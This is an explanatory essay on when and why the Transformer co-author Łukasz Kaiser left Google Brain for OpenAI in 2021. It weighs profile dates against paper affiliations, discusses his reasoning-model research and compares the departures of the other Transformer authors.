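# Łukasz Kaiser's move from Google Brain to OpenAI in 2021

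## Who Łukasz Kaiser is and when he changed employers

Łukasz Kaiser is a Polish computer scientist who works on deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on examples. With seven others, he co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. He joined Google in 2013, became a senior researcher in its deep-learning team, Google Brain, and moved to OpenAI in 2021. The year is undisputed, but the month is less certain, and research papers are better evidence for it than biographies.

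### From automata theory to Google

Before he worked on language models, Kaiser specialised in logic and automata theory, the study of abstract machines and what they can compute. He took a master's degree at the University of Wrocław and, in 2008, a doctorate at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. According to the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki, his dissertation was titled *Logic and Games on Automatic Structures* and won the E.W. Beth Dissertation Prize in 2009. After working as a postdoctoral researcher, he took a permanent post in late 2010 with the CNRS, France's national research organisation, based at Paris Diderot University.

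Kaiser gave up that tenured job for industry. In *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), a talk that OpenAI put online, he recalled that he joined Google "towards the end of 2013". He also said that a researcher in automata theory can look away for a few years and return to the same problems, whereas in AI it can feel as if a great deal happens every week.

At Google he worked on models and on the software that other people use to build them. He was a co-author of TensorFlow, a library for training neural networks that Google opened to the public in 2015. He also worked on the Transformer and Tensor2Tensor, which both came out in 2017. Tensor2Tensor is a collection of ready-made models and datasets that, according to IQ.wiki, contained the first public code for the Transformer. Its successor was Trax, which its project page describes as a library maintained by Google Brain's own researchers and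 engineers. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, counts 1,530 recorded changes to the Trax code by 81 people. Kaiser made 283 of them, the second-highest number. Trax is a minor project by comparison, but it comes up again below because people have used its decline as a clue to when he left.

### Google Brain, OpenAI and the technology in 2021

Google started Google Brain in 2011. By 2021 the team was part of the company's research division, Google Research, so papers often list its members under that name. The team did open-ended research using Google's computing resources, published much of its work, and released free tools such as TensorFlow. In April 2023, Google merged the team with DeepMind, its other large AI laboratory, and dropped the Google Brain name.

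OpenAI was younger and much smaller. Ilya Sutskever, a former Google researcher, and others founded it in San Francisco in 2015. By 2021 it was known mainly for GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Few people outside the field had heard of the research company when Kaiser joined. It became famous after releasing ChatGPT in late 2022.

The two organisations shared a technology, since the T in GPT stands for Transformer. Kaiser explained the design in his 2025 talk by comparing it with earlier recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and stores everything it has processed in a single fixed-size block of numbers. It is slow to train because each step has to wait for the previous one, and the block has little room for a long text. In a Transformer, each word or word-piece can draw directly on the others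 in the text (or on all the earlier ones when the model is writing), so training can handle all the words at once. However, the work grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons between words. Much of Kaiser's later research at Google aimed to reduce this work.

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection. Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Part of its appeal in 2021 was that the gains were predictable. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT models of several sizes on public computer code and measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not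 seen. The loss was proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.13, so a model ten times larger had a loss about a quarter lower (10^(−0.13) is about 0.74).

Problems that take several steps were harder to solve by making models larger. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 school mathematics problems and trained GPT-3 models on them. They estimated, by a rough extrapolation they called naive, that a model trained this way would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. They also found that a smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its working before the answer, but only 5.2% when it had to give the answer straight away.

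Reasoning models build on that observation. They are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is the best-known early example. Most of the extra training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to an answer that a checker can confirm. OpenAI offered no reasoning model in 2021, so the term should be applied to that year with care.

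### What the profiles say about the date

No 2021 announcement of the move from Kaiser or OpenAI has been found, and the profile pages disagree about the dates. IQ.wiki has Kaiser at Google Brain from August 2013 to April 2021, and at OpenAI from April 2021. Another published profile has him at Google Brain from October 2013 to June 2021. A third, TeamDay's *Lukasz Kaiser*, gives only years and starts his time there in 2014. In *General Question about Trax*, a thread on the forum of the online course provider DeepLearning.AI, a learner wrote that Kaiser left Google for OpenAI in June 2021, but cited no source. Others write "mid 2021". The forum post and the "mid 2021" date may well come from the profile that gives June, in which case they are not independent evidence for it.

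Press accounts do not settle the dates either. They give Kaiser's time at Google Brain as "more than seven years", which fits both August 2013 to April 2021 and October 2013 to June 2021, each about seven years and eight months. Even a start in early 2014 would allow for seven full years.

Kaiser's own recollection, "towards the end of 2013", fits October better than August, so the profile that begins in October probably has the better starting date. That might be a reason to trust its closing date slightly more, but he was speaking off the cuff about something twelve years in the past, and a profile with the right starting date can still have the wrong closing date.

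Pages of this kind should also be read with caution in general. DeepLearning.AI's profile, *Łukasz Kaiser*, still describes him as a Staff Research Scientist at Google Brain. A database of computer-science authors has an entry, *Lukasz Kaiser*, that includes a February 2025 paper on reasoning models but lists his affiliations as Google Brain, Paris and Aachen, with no mention of OpenAI. Either page alone would suggest that he never moved. IQ.wiki presents Kaiser as co-founder and chief scientist of Pathway, a data-processing company, from January 2020, but the biography that OpenAI published with his talk doesn't mention this. If IQ.wiki is wrong about that job, the month it gives for a different job needs support from another source.

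### What the papers show

The best single piece of evidence for Kaiser's move is the author list of the paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. The version dated 14 July 2021 lists Kaiser among its 58 authors and gives his employer as OpenAI.

The affiliations in this list were compiled with some care, which matters because an affiliation can be honorary or out of date. Five of the 58 people listed had already left OpenAI, four of them for Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff founded that year. They are listed under their new employers, with a note that they did the work while at OpenAI. Kaiser's entry has no such note and no second affiliation with Google. There would be no good reason to list him this way if he were still at Google, so he had joined OpenAI by 14 July 2021.

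He had probably arrived somewhat earlier, since he would have needed time to contribute to the paper. How much time is hard to guess, because on a paper with 58 authors some will have done a great deal and others fairly little. If he started at the beginning of June, he would have had about six weeks. The Codex paper is easily consistent with an April start, and a June start is still possible.

Papers from later in 2021 are easier to misread. *Sparse is Enough in Scaling Transformers* (Jaszczur, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2021), which Kaiser co-wrote, appeared in November. It makes Transformers more efficient by switching on only a small part of the network for each word. In a model with 17 billion parameters, this cut the time to produce one word-piece from 3.69 seconds to 0.18. Five of the seven authors are listed under Google Research. Kaiser is listed under OpenAI, with the footnote "Work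 done while at Google Research".

Without that footnote, a reader might infer from the affiliation alone that the paper was among Kaiser's first projects at OpenAI, or from the co-authors and date alone that he was still working at Google in November. Both mistakes come from confusing the date of a paper with the date of the research. Writing up, review and revision take months, and an author who changes jobs in the meantime will normally list the new employer on the title page.

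The delay can be estimated for this paper. On 26 May 2021 Kaiser gave a talk at Pi Campus in Rome, and a listener's notes on it, *Efficient Transformers*, cover the same method in some detail, including the low-rank matrix used to select which parts of a layer to switch on. The notes describe the results as soon to be published. The work was therefore well advanced by late May, and the paper came out nearly six months later. The notes do not name Kaiser's employer at the time, and he could have presented his Google work in May whether he had left in April or was about to leave in June.

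*Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2021), posted in October 2021, describes Hourglass, a model that merges neighbouring words into groups in its middle layers so that it has a shorter sequence to process. The title page lists Kaiser under OpenAI, this time with no footnote about where he did the work, so it doesn't show whether he contributed before the move, after it, or both. His co-authors are at the University of Warsaw and Google Research, and the code is part of Google's own copy of Trax. The revised version of April 2022 is a poor guide to his affiliation in October 2021, because authors can update their affiliations when they revise. The author database lists the paper under 2022, the year of its conference publication, rather than 2021.

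The paper by Cobbe and colleagues also came out in October 2021 and is much easier to interpret. It lists twelve authors, including Kaiser, all under OpenAI. That month, then, he was an author on one paper from his old collaborators and another from his new employer, as one would expect a few months after a change of jobs. This fits a departure in April or June equally well.

Publication lag does not weaken the Codex evidence in the same way. A delay can make old work at Google look recent, or attach OpenAI's name to research Kaiser did before he joined, but a title page from July 2021 could not have listed him as an OpenAI employee if he joined in August. The papers therefore put a firm limit on how late he can have joined OpenAI, but they provide almost no evidence of how early he left Google.

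The evidence places Kaiser's move between April and 14 July 2021. The July limit comes from a document that OpenAI researchers wrote at the time. The April limit comes from IQ.wiki, and a better source could change it. June has slightly more support than the other months, mainly because the profile that gives it also agrees better with what Kaiser remembers about 2013, but this is weak evidence. It is safe to state as fact that he had moved by mid-July 2021, but a June move is only probable.

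## Why he moved: what he has said and what his work shows

The most direct source for Kaiser's reasons is an interview he gave to the MAD Podcast, hosted by the technology investor Matt Turck, on 26 November 2025. The chapter from 28:42 to 32:49 is titled "From Google Brain to OpenAI: culture, scale and GPUs". GPUs are the chips used to train and run most neural networks. The show notes list only topics, so they don't make clear whether Kaiser or Turck raised each one, or whether Kaiser gave any of them as a reason for moving. He might equally have been describing differences he noticed after he arrived.

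"GPUs" is the hardest of the three to interpret. Google had enormous computing resources in 2021, much of it on chips of its own design, so a company-wide shortage can't be the explanation. Perhaps OpenAI gave each project a larger share, but that is a guess. Anyone who needs Kaiser's stated reasons can listen to those four minutes, though he was speaking more than four years after the move, and knowing how well OpenAI had done may have affected his account.

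### Other interviews and the OpenAI talk

The AI Podcast released another interview, *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google*, in December 2025. It spends nearly eight minutes on "Culture in AI labs: Pressure vs. collaboration", but none of its 24 chapter titles refers to his change of employer. A TeamDay news item about *Lukasz Kaiser*, which appears to summarize the same conversation, includes no reason for the move. It does quote him calling GPUs and energy "the ultimate bottleneck".

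A third podcast, Unsupervised Learning, has a chapter on "OpenAI's Bet on Reasoning" in its episode *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*. The undated show notes describe Kaiser as a "former researcher at both Google Brain and OpenAI", which would mean that he has since left OpenAI too. No other source has turned up to confirm this. The AI Podcast introduced him as a lead researcher at OpenAI in December 2025, so if the show notes are right, he probably left after that.

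The fullest source in Kaiser's own words is his October 2025 talk to the OpenAI Forum, the company's public events programme. He covers the period from his early years at Google to OpenAI's reasoning models but does not mention changing employers. In the question session, someone recalls a "first week at OpenAI" on "Wojciech's team", presumably that of the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The speaker is almost certainly the host, although OpenAI's transcript has no speaker labels and the remark could easily be mistaken for Kaiser's. It comes just after she thanks him for an answer, and she later says that the Forum began in OpenAI's research organisation.

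The transcript doesn't show that OpenAI's mission attracted Kaiser, though the summary OpenAI published above it might suggest so by describing the talk as "deeply values-aligned" and concerned with safety. Kaiser brings up safety only when discussing self-driving cars. He hopes that AI will help to cure diseases, and he welcomes the chance for university groups to work on reasoning models, but he doesn't connect either with his choice of employer.

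TeamDay's profile, *Lukasz Kaiser*, offers another motive, that he chose to remain an engineer while his co-authors founded companies. It supports this with a quotation from someone who introduced Kaiser to an audience as "the only person who is still an engineer". Even if the description is fair, it would explain why he didn't start a company but not why he left Google, where he could have remained an engineer.

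Kaiser also knew Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2021, whom he called "my friend" in the talk and credited with one of its main ideas. The two had overlapped at Google and wrote *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* together in 2015, shortly before Sutskever left to help found OpenAI. Kaiser doesn't say in the talk that Sutskever recruited him, and their friendship alone doesn't establish it.

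### Learning from less data

Because there is no reason in Kaiser's own words, writers tend to infer from his later work that he went to OpenAI for scaling and reasoning. The Forum talk is the best place to test this inference, because in it he asked what he considers the important question in AI, whether machines can learn from less data. He acknowledged that other people would rather ask how to use more GPUs.

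His first example was self-driving cars. The ones he used in San Francisco couldn't take him across the bridge to Berkeley, although a person who had driven as much in the city could drive anywhere in California. He thinks the same weakness holds AI back in science. A model can train on 100,000 earlier examples for programming competitions, but a mathematician studying a new kind of object may have only three or four papers to go on.

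Kaiser says that learning from less data takes a "computationally more powerful model". He uses "powerful" roughly as it is used in his old field, automata theory, to describe how much memory a model can use and how many operations it can carry out on an input of a given length. By this measure, a Transformer is more powerful than a recurrent network because its memory grows with the text. A reasoning model is more powerful still because it can vary the length of its chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering. If the chain has *m* words, memory grows with *m* and the number of operations with *m*², so the model can use more of both on a harder problem. In practice, the computing resources needed for long texts set a limit.

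This kind of power is useful only if training can find good settings for the model. Kaiser borrowed a picture from Sutskever in which one circle holds powerful models and another holds models that learn well. He recalled that some researchers once thought the circles didn't overlap, and he described progress in AI as pushing them together.

To show how reasoning models can learn from less data, he used the example of asking when the San Francisco zoo opens. A plain language model must have memorised the answer, and the hours may have changed since. A reasoning model can learn from a few examples to search the web and read the page, and the same procedure works for every other zoo.

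Kaiser still needs GPUs, because on his account a model gets more out of each example by computing more. He also called scaled-up pre-training "super useful", because a reasoning model has to start from a model that has already learned a great deal of language. But he doubted that size alone would be enough. A network with more layers predicts better, but it also needs more training data, almost in proportion to its size.

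He said early papers on scaling had suggested otherwise and later work corrected them. He didn't name the papers, but his description fits a 2020 study by OpenAI researchers and a 2022 study from DeepMind. If he meant those, the correction came after his move. In 2021, someone who wanted machines to learn from less data could reasonably have expected larger models to help. The contrast Kaiser drew in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that scaling did not attract him to OpenAI.

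### The school mathematics test

Kaiser also described the result that led his team away from relying on size. They had tested language models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from the paper by Cobbe and colleagues. He recalled that the models solved about 35% of the problems, and that reaching 60% seemed to require hundreds of trillions of parameters. The internet wouldn't have had enough text to train such a model.

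Kaiser co-wrote the paper with eleven others. Its rough estimate was that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80%, assuming that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. If GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, solved 35%, the score rises by about 9.5 points for each tenfold increase and passes 60% at about 80 trillion parameters. That is still over 400 times the size of GPT-3, but a few times lower than the number Kaiser gave from memory four years later.

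The paper proposed a way to improve results without a larger model. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a model to write out solutions step by step. They had it produce 100 attempts at each training problem and marked each attempt right or wrong by its final answer. They used these marks to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate how likely a solution was to be correct. To answer a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest.

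With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one of 175 billion without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues compared the gain to making the model about 30 times larger. Generating more solutions per problem improved results up to about 400 solutions, then made them worse, probably because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

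In the talk, Kaiser moved directly from the GSM8K projection to OpenAI's later models, saying "that's how we got to Reasoning Models". The paper does have several features of reasoning models, including written-out steps, answers that can be checked, and extra computation on each problem. But its verifier only chose among finished solutions, whereas training a reasoning model changes the model that writes them. Kaiser explained that the usual way of training a network, which adjusts its numbers in small calculated steps, doesn't work directly here because the chain of thought consists of separately chosen words. OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead.

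### When the reasoning work began

OpenAI released the first version of o1 on 12 September 2024. In a post about the launch, quoted in TeamDay's profile, Kaiser wrote of "leading this research with my colleagues for almost 3 years". That puts the start in the last months of 2021, close to the publication of the GSM8K paper. He had joined OpenAI by mid-July, so by his own account he began leading this research roughly two to eight months after he arrived. In the Forum talk he said only that the team had worked on it for "a few years" before the release.

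In the same post, he added that he had been "working on related ideas even longer". His interest may date from his time at Google, but he didn't say which ideas he meant or when he started on them. The phrase could refer to work he began in his first month at OpenAI or to his work with Sutskever in 2015.

His words "with my colleagues" are also relevant. TeamDay credits Kaiser with leading the team that developed o1, but he was far from the only senior person involved. Jerry Tworek, who co-wrote the GSM8K paper with him, had been at OpenAI since 2019 and also worked on the approach that became o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Kaiser may have brought some of the ideas with him, but he joined colleagues who could have been thinking along the same lines.

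Kaiser also worked on projects other than reasoning at OpenAI. His biography for a Danish conference, *Lukasz Kaiser*, mentions GPT-4 and Codex, and TeamDay describes him as the "long-context lead" for GPT-4, the large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Long context means handling long texts, a problem he had already worked on in his last years at Google. This part of his job looks like a continuation of his work there, on a model that OpenAI had built largely by scaling.

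The reasoning work produced much larger gains in mathematics. In the talk, Kaiser cited scores on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students in the United States. Models of the GPT-4 generation scored about 13%, o1-preview 56% and the full o1 83%. He recalled that 80% had seemed very hard to reach. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since by late 2026 AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics.

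He took the AIME results as proof that reasoning models learn from less data, because the second stage of training used only a modest number of mathematics and coding problems. But the models had already been pre-trained on much of the internet, and they also did far more computation before answering. The scores show that the method worked very well, but they don't separate the effect of using data better from the effect of thinking for longer.

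### Whether scaling and reasoning explain the move

One possible explanation for the move is that OpenAI let Kaiser pursue a long-standing interest in learning from limited data. There is good evidence for the interest. The network in his 2015 paper with Sutskever learned to add and multiply short binary numbers and then handled much longer ones, an early case of learning a general procedure from limited examples. In the Forum talk, he pointed out that the 2017 Transformer paper included a test on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, in which the new design did well despite scarce training data. The host also mentioned his 2019 research on Atari games. In that project, Kaiser and his colleagues trained a program on the equivalent of about two hours of play, far less than most methods then needed.

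He did all of this work at Google, which for years gave him room to study how models could learn more from less, and published the results. This interest helps explain what he chose to work on at OpenAI, but it would explain why he left only if there was something he wanted to try and couldn't at Google.

The other interpretation is that he found this research direction after he joined OpenAI, and people later assumed it was why he moved. The dates fit this better. He began leading the research only in late 2021, and his own account of how it began depends on a set of problems that OpenAI created. His last projects at Google were about making large Transformers more efficient, and nothing in them points to o1. Researchers who have spent years on a successful project also tend to describe their earlier work as leading up to it. The September 2024 post already includes praise of the new models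 for learning from less data, but it too was written three years after the move.

The two readings are compatible. Kaiser probably arrived with a general interest in models that do more computation and need fewer examples, and then found a specific way to pursue it with his new colleagues. There is no sign that he or anyone else had a plan to build reasoning models in the spring of 2021, so it would be a mistake to say he left Google for that reason.

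Scaling is a more plausible attraction, since GPT-3 was OpenAI's best-known achievement at the time and "scale" is in the title of the podcast chapter about the move. But Google was building very large models too. In January 2021, Google Brain researchers described one with 1.6 trillion parameters, although it used only a small fraction of them for each word. Google Brain also worked on reasoning soon after Kaiser left. Its January 2022 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a few worked examples were enough to make a large model write out its steps and solve more problems. Kaiser could have pursued either subject at Google, so if they influenced his decision, it was probably because of how OpenAI worked on them.

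## How the other Transformer authors left Google

Kaiser's seven co-authors also left Google, and a few have publicly explained why. The dates and destinations of the eight departures only partly fit the common account that a large, slow company lost the inventors of its most important technology.

| Author | Left Google | First destination | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | February 2017 | NEAR, a blockchain company he co-founded | NEAR |
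| Aidan Gomez | September 2019 | Cohere, a business AI company he co-founded | Cohere |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Mid-2021 | Inceptive, a biotechnology company he co-founded | Inceptive |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Between April and mid-July 2021 | OpenAI, as an employee | At OpenAI in late 2025, unclear since; adviser to Pathway |
| Ashish Vaswani | Late 2021 | Adept, an AI company he co-founded | Nvidia, since June 2026 |
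| Niki Parmar | Late 2021 | Adept, as co-founder | Co-founded Essential AI in 2022; reportedly at Anthropic since |
| Noam Shazeer | Late 2021 | Character.AI, a chatbot company he co-founded | OpenAI (joining announced June 2026) |
| Llion Jones | Announced July 2023 | Sakana AI, a research company he co-founded | Sakana AI |

The first and last departures were more than six years apart. Polosukhin left about four months before the Transformer paper came out, so he can't have been reacting to what Google did with it. Five of the eight left in 2021, but Uszkoreit and Kaiser went around the middle of the year and the other three towards the end, and only Vaswani and Parmar went to the same company.

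Other companies were losing people too. In July 2022, *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta* (Kahn, 2022) described several new companies building digital assistants. Adept had raised $65 million and still expected to need some months to get a first product to customers. The available funding gave researchers a reason to leave any large employer and start a company. This probably explains part of the group of departures in 2021, but not Kaiser's, since he took a job at OpenAI.

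Some of the authors have moved again. Shazeer returned to Google in 2024 under a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI and became one of three leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, where he was to lead research on model architecture. He had also left Google before 2021. iFeng's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) recalls a podcast in which he joked that he seemed to rejoin Google every twelve years, in 2000, 2012 and 2024.

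Vaswani and Parmar left Adept and co-founded Essential AI in December 2022. Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* that Nvidia hired Essential AI's team, including Vaswani, in June 2026. Parmar had reportedly moved to Anthropic before then.

### The case against Google

The broadest criticism of Google came from a July 2023 Bloomberg Opinion column, republished by Advisor Perspectives. Former Google scientists and engineers told the columnist that when the Transformer was new, ideas needed approval from several layers of management. The columnist added that Google Brain lacked a clear strategy, which left many researchers preoccupied with promotion and getting their names on papers. Polosukhin complained about the bar for new products: "Google doesn't move unless [an idea is] a billion-dollar business". Building a business that large usually takes many failed attempts,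 which the columnist thought Google didn't always tolerate.

The columnist also compared the two companies' sizes. Glass.ai, a firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, estimated that 7,133 of Google's roughly 140,000 employees worked on AI. OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers among some 375 staff. The ratio of about 48 to 1 probably exaggerates the difference, because "working on AI" is a broader category than AI research. Google's AI employees outnumbered OpenAI's whole staff by about 19 to 1. These figures are from 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and neither company was the same size when five of the authors left in 2021.

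Shazeer built the chatbot LaMDA with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, and left in frustration when Google was slow to turn it into a product, according to Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. Before leaving, he is thought to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, calling Google too bureaucratic and too afraid of risk to beat smaller rivals. He and De Freitas then founded Character.AI and released their own chatbots.

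Parmar gave a similar explanation, telling Kahn in 2022 that Google set up its AI research to improve existing products, not to create new kinds of product. At Adept, she said, "we can have both research and product together". The company was building software that would carry out instructions in other programs, such as fetching figures from a database and charting them.

Google's defenders say it was being careful. The Bloomberg columnist answered that slowness can also come from inertia. In his 2026 article, Kahn reported a fuller defence, that Google has billions of users and large profits to protect, so it can't take the risks that a loss-making start-up can.

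The defence is fairly convincing for chatbots, because one that invents facts could do more harm to a search engine people rely on than to a little-known research company. The defence is much weaker for translation, the task the Transformer was designed for. Google already ran a translation service, and Uszkoreit had found that the new design translated English into German far more accurately. Google still took a long time to use the design in that service, according to the column in Advisor Perspectives.

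### Whether these explanations fit Kaiser

The column mentions Kaiser once, as one of several researchers who joined the Transformer project after it started. It doesn't quote him or explain why he left. Any of its explanations could apply to him, but each needs some evidence from what he did.

The product complaints explain Kaiser's departure least well. At Google he mostly produced research papers and free software, and he was still producing both in his last months there. There is no sign that Google refused to launch a product of his, as it did with Shazeer. The layers of approval also date from around 2017, and Kaiser stayed for about four more years, so even if they bothered him, something else must have prompted him to leave in 2021.

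The lack of direction at Google Brain could have mattered more to him. A team without a common plan gives its members a lot of freedom, but it may also spread people and chips over many projects. A researcher who wanted a large group working on one model might have preferred OpenAI. Eight people wrote the Transformer paper, whereas the Codex paper of July 2021 had 58 authors. This explanation would fit the podcast chapter title that mentions scale and GPUs, but it is still a guess.

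Kaiser was also the only one of the eight who didn't leave for a company he had founded or co-founded. The other seven had control and a large share of the ownership, but they also had to find money and customers. By July 2023 the authors' companies were worth about $4.1 billion together, the Bloomberg columnist estimated. Kaiser joined a laboratory that already had models, computers and colleagues. Parmar's wish to build a company clearly doesn't apply to him, but her wish to keep research close to products might, since a version of Codex was already running GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot.

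This difference was clearer in 2021 than it is now. Shazeer has since chosen OpenAI too, and Vaswani works for one of the world's largest companies.

### The claim that he co-founded Pathway

Pathway's own pages describe Kaiser as a backer, contradicting IQ.wiki's claim that he is the company's co-founder and chief scientist. *Who We Are* lists him among Pathway's supporters, as a business angel (someone who invests their own money in a young company) and its "very first backer". The *Media kit* places him among "investors and advisors".

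News reports match the company's account. Laoun (2024), in *Polish-founded startup Pathway secures $10M led by TQ Ventures*, named four founders: Zuzanna Stamirowska, Claire Nouet, Jan Chorowski and Adrian Kosowski. Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish AI company challenging OpenAI and Anthropic* names three of them and also leaves Kaiser out. Kosowski is the company's chief scientific officer, so IQ.wiki may have confused the two men's roles.

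Kaiser was almost certainly only an early investor, since a young AI company would have every reason to advertise a Transformer author as a founder. This also weakens the case for IQ.wiki's dating of his move to April.

He later supported Pathway's September 2025 paper on BDH, a design meant to replace the Transformer, according to XYZ's *Pathway wants to rewrite the economics of AI*, which covers the company's August 2026 funding round. He now advises Pathway on its research direction.

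He also helped check one of its results. The test, ARC-AGI-1, gives a system a few examples of how small coloured grids change, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A small BDH model solved 29.5% of 400 public tasks at about $0.0007 each. Pathway compared it with an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Luna on a low setting, which scored 34.2% at about 11 times the cost. XYZ describes the replication by Kaiser and Richard Zhong of New York University as independent. That overstates its independence, because Kaiser has invested in Pathway and advises it. The work suits his interest in learning from little data.

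### Whether he is still at OpenAI

Kaiser was still at OpenAI in late 2025, but the undated Unsupervised Learning notes describe him as a former researcher there. Coverage from 2026 is also unclear. The XYZ article says he "later worked at OpenAI", which suggests he had left, but an investor commenting in the same article calls him "Łukasz Kaiser of OpenAI". The investor may have used an old affiliation, or the reporter may not have meant the past tense to imply that he had left.

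Kaiser may have left OpenAI during 2026, but the evidence is too thin to state it as fact. His work for Pathway doesn't show that he left, because he was already supporting its research in September 2025, and OpenAI still listed him as a researcher that October. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have announced a departure, and the press would normally report one by a Transformer author.

### Tworek's complaint about OpenAI

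If researchers have more freedom at small laboratories than at large companies, OpenAI should have become less attractive to them as it grew. The experience of Jerry Tworek, who worked with Kaiser on reasoning, gives some support to this. OpenAI had around 30 employees when Tworek joined in 2019, according to The Decoder, and he later ran its reasoning team.

Panda (2026), in *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years*, reported Tworek's resignation on 7 January. Tworek told colleagues in a message that he wanted to try "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*). In a later podcast interview, summarised by The Decoder, he said that risky fundamental research was no longer possible at a company that put measures such as user growth first.

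Shazeer and Parmar thought Google was too slow to turn its research into products, whereas Tworek thought products had crowded out research at OpenAI. A company can launch products quickly and still be a poor place to try an unusual idea. By the same reasoning, the lack of direction that the Bloomberg columnist criticised at Google Brain may have suited some researchers.

Tworek said that all the main AI companies, not just OpenAI, were refining the same Transformer technology, and that high pay made researchers reluctant to risk their jobs on uncertain ideas. He also blamed rigid divisions between teams. He wanted to work on new architectures and on models that keep learning while in use.

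Some later news fits his account. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reported in 2026 that the company was dividing its science group among other teams. The research lead for its video model, Sora, was also leaving, a month after OpenAI decided to close the Sora app. But companies reorganise for many reasons, and Tworek had stayed for nearly seven years. In that time OpenAI backed the work that became o1, which was also a risky research project when it began.

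Kaiser joined OpenAI more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when the company had far fewer users to consider. Tworek's description of OpenAI in 2026 therefore doesn't show that Kaiser was wrong if he expected more freedom there in 2021. It also doesn't explain why Kaiser left, if he has.

### Google's losses in June 2026

Two days after Shazeer announced his second departure from Google, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Google's shares fell by more than 5% the following Monday, which Kahn attributed to the two departures. He also reported that current and former employees still called the company bureaucratic and risk-averse.

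Neither man gave a public reason. Kahn doubted that money was the main reason, since both were already very well paid, and thought Jumper would have moved only for a better scientific opportunity. Axios pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, which could make new staff a lot of money. It also mentioned access to computing power and each company's chance of leading the field.

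Two prominent resignations in one week are weak evidence about the thousands of people working on AI at Google, and OpenAI was losing senior staff in the same period. Axios also cautioned against treating the moves as alike, since Shazeer and Jumper went to direct rivals, while Nvidia's hiring of the Essential AI team was closer to the ordinary absorption of a start-up.

Shazeer is usually said to have left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release his chatbot. His second departure, in June 2026, complicates that account, because by then Google had released Gemini to the public and made him one of the project's leaders. This move looks more like Kaiser's than his first does, since both men left Google for research jobs at OpenAI. But Kaiser joined when OpenAI was small and had no public share sale in prospect, so the financial motives suggested for researchers in 2026 are a poor guide to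 his.
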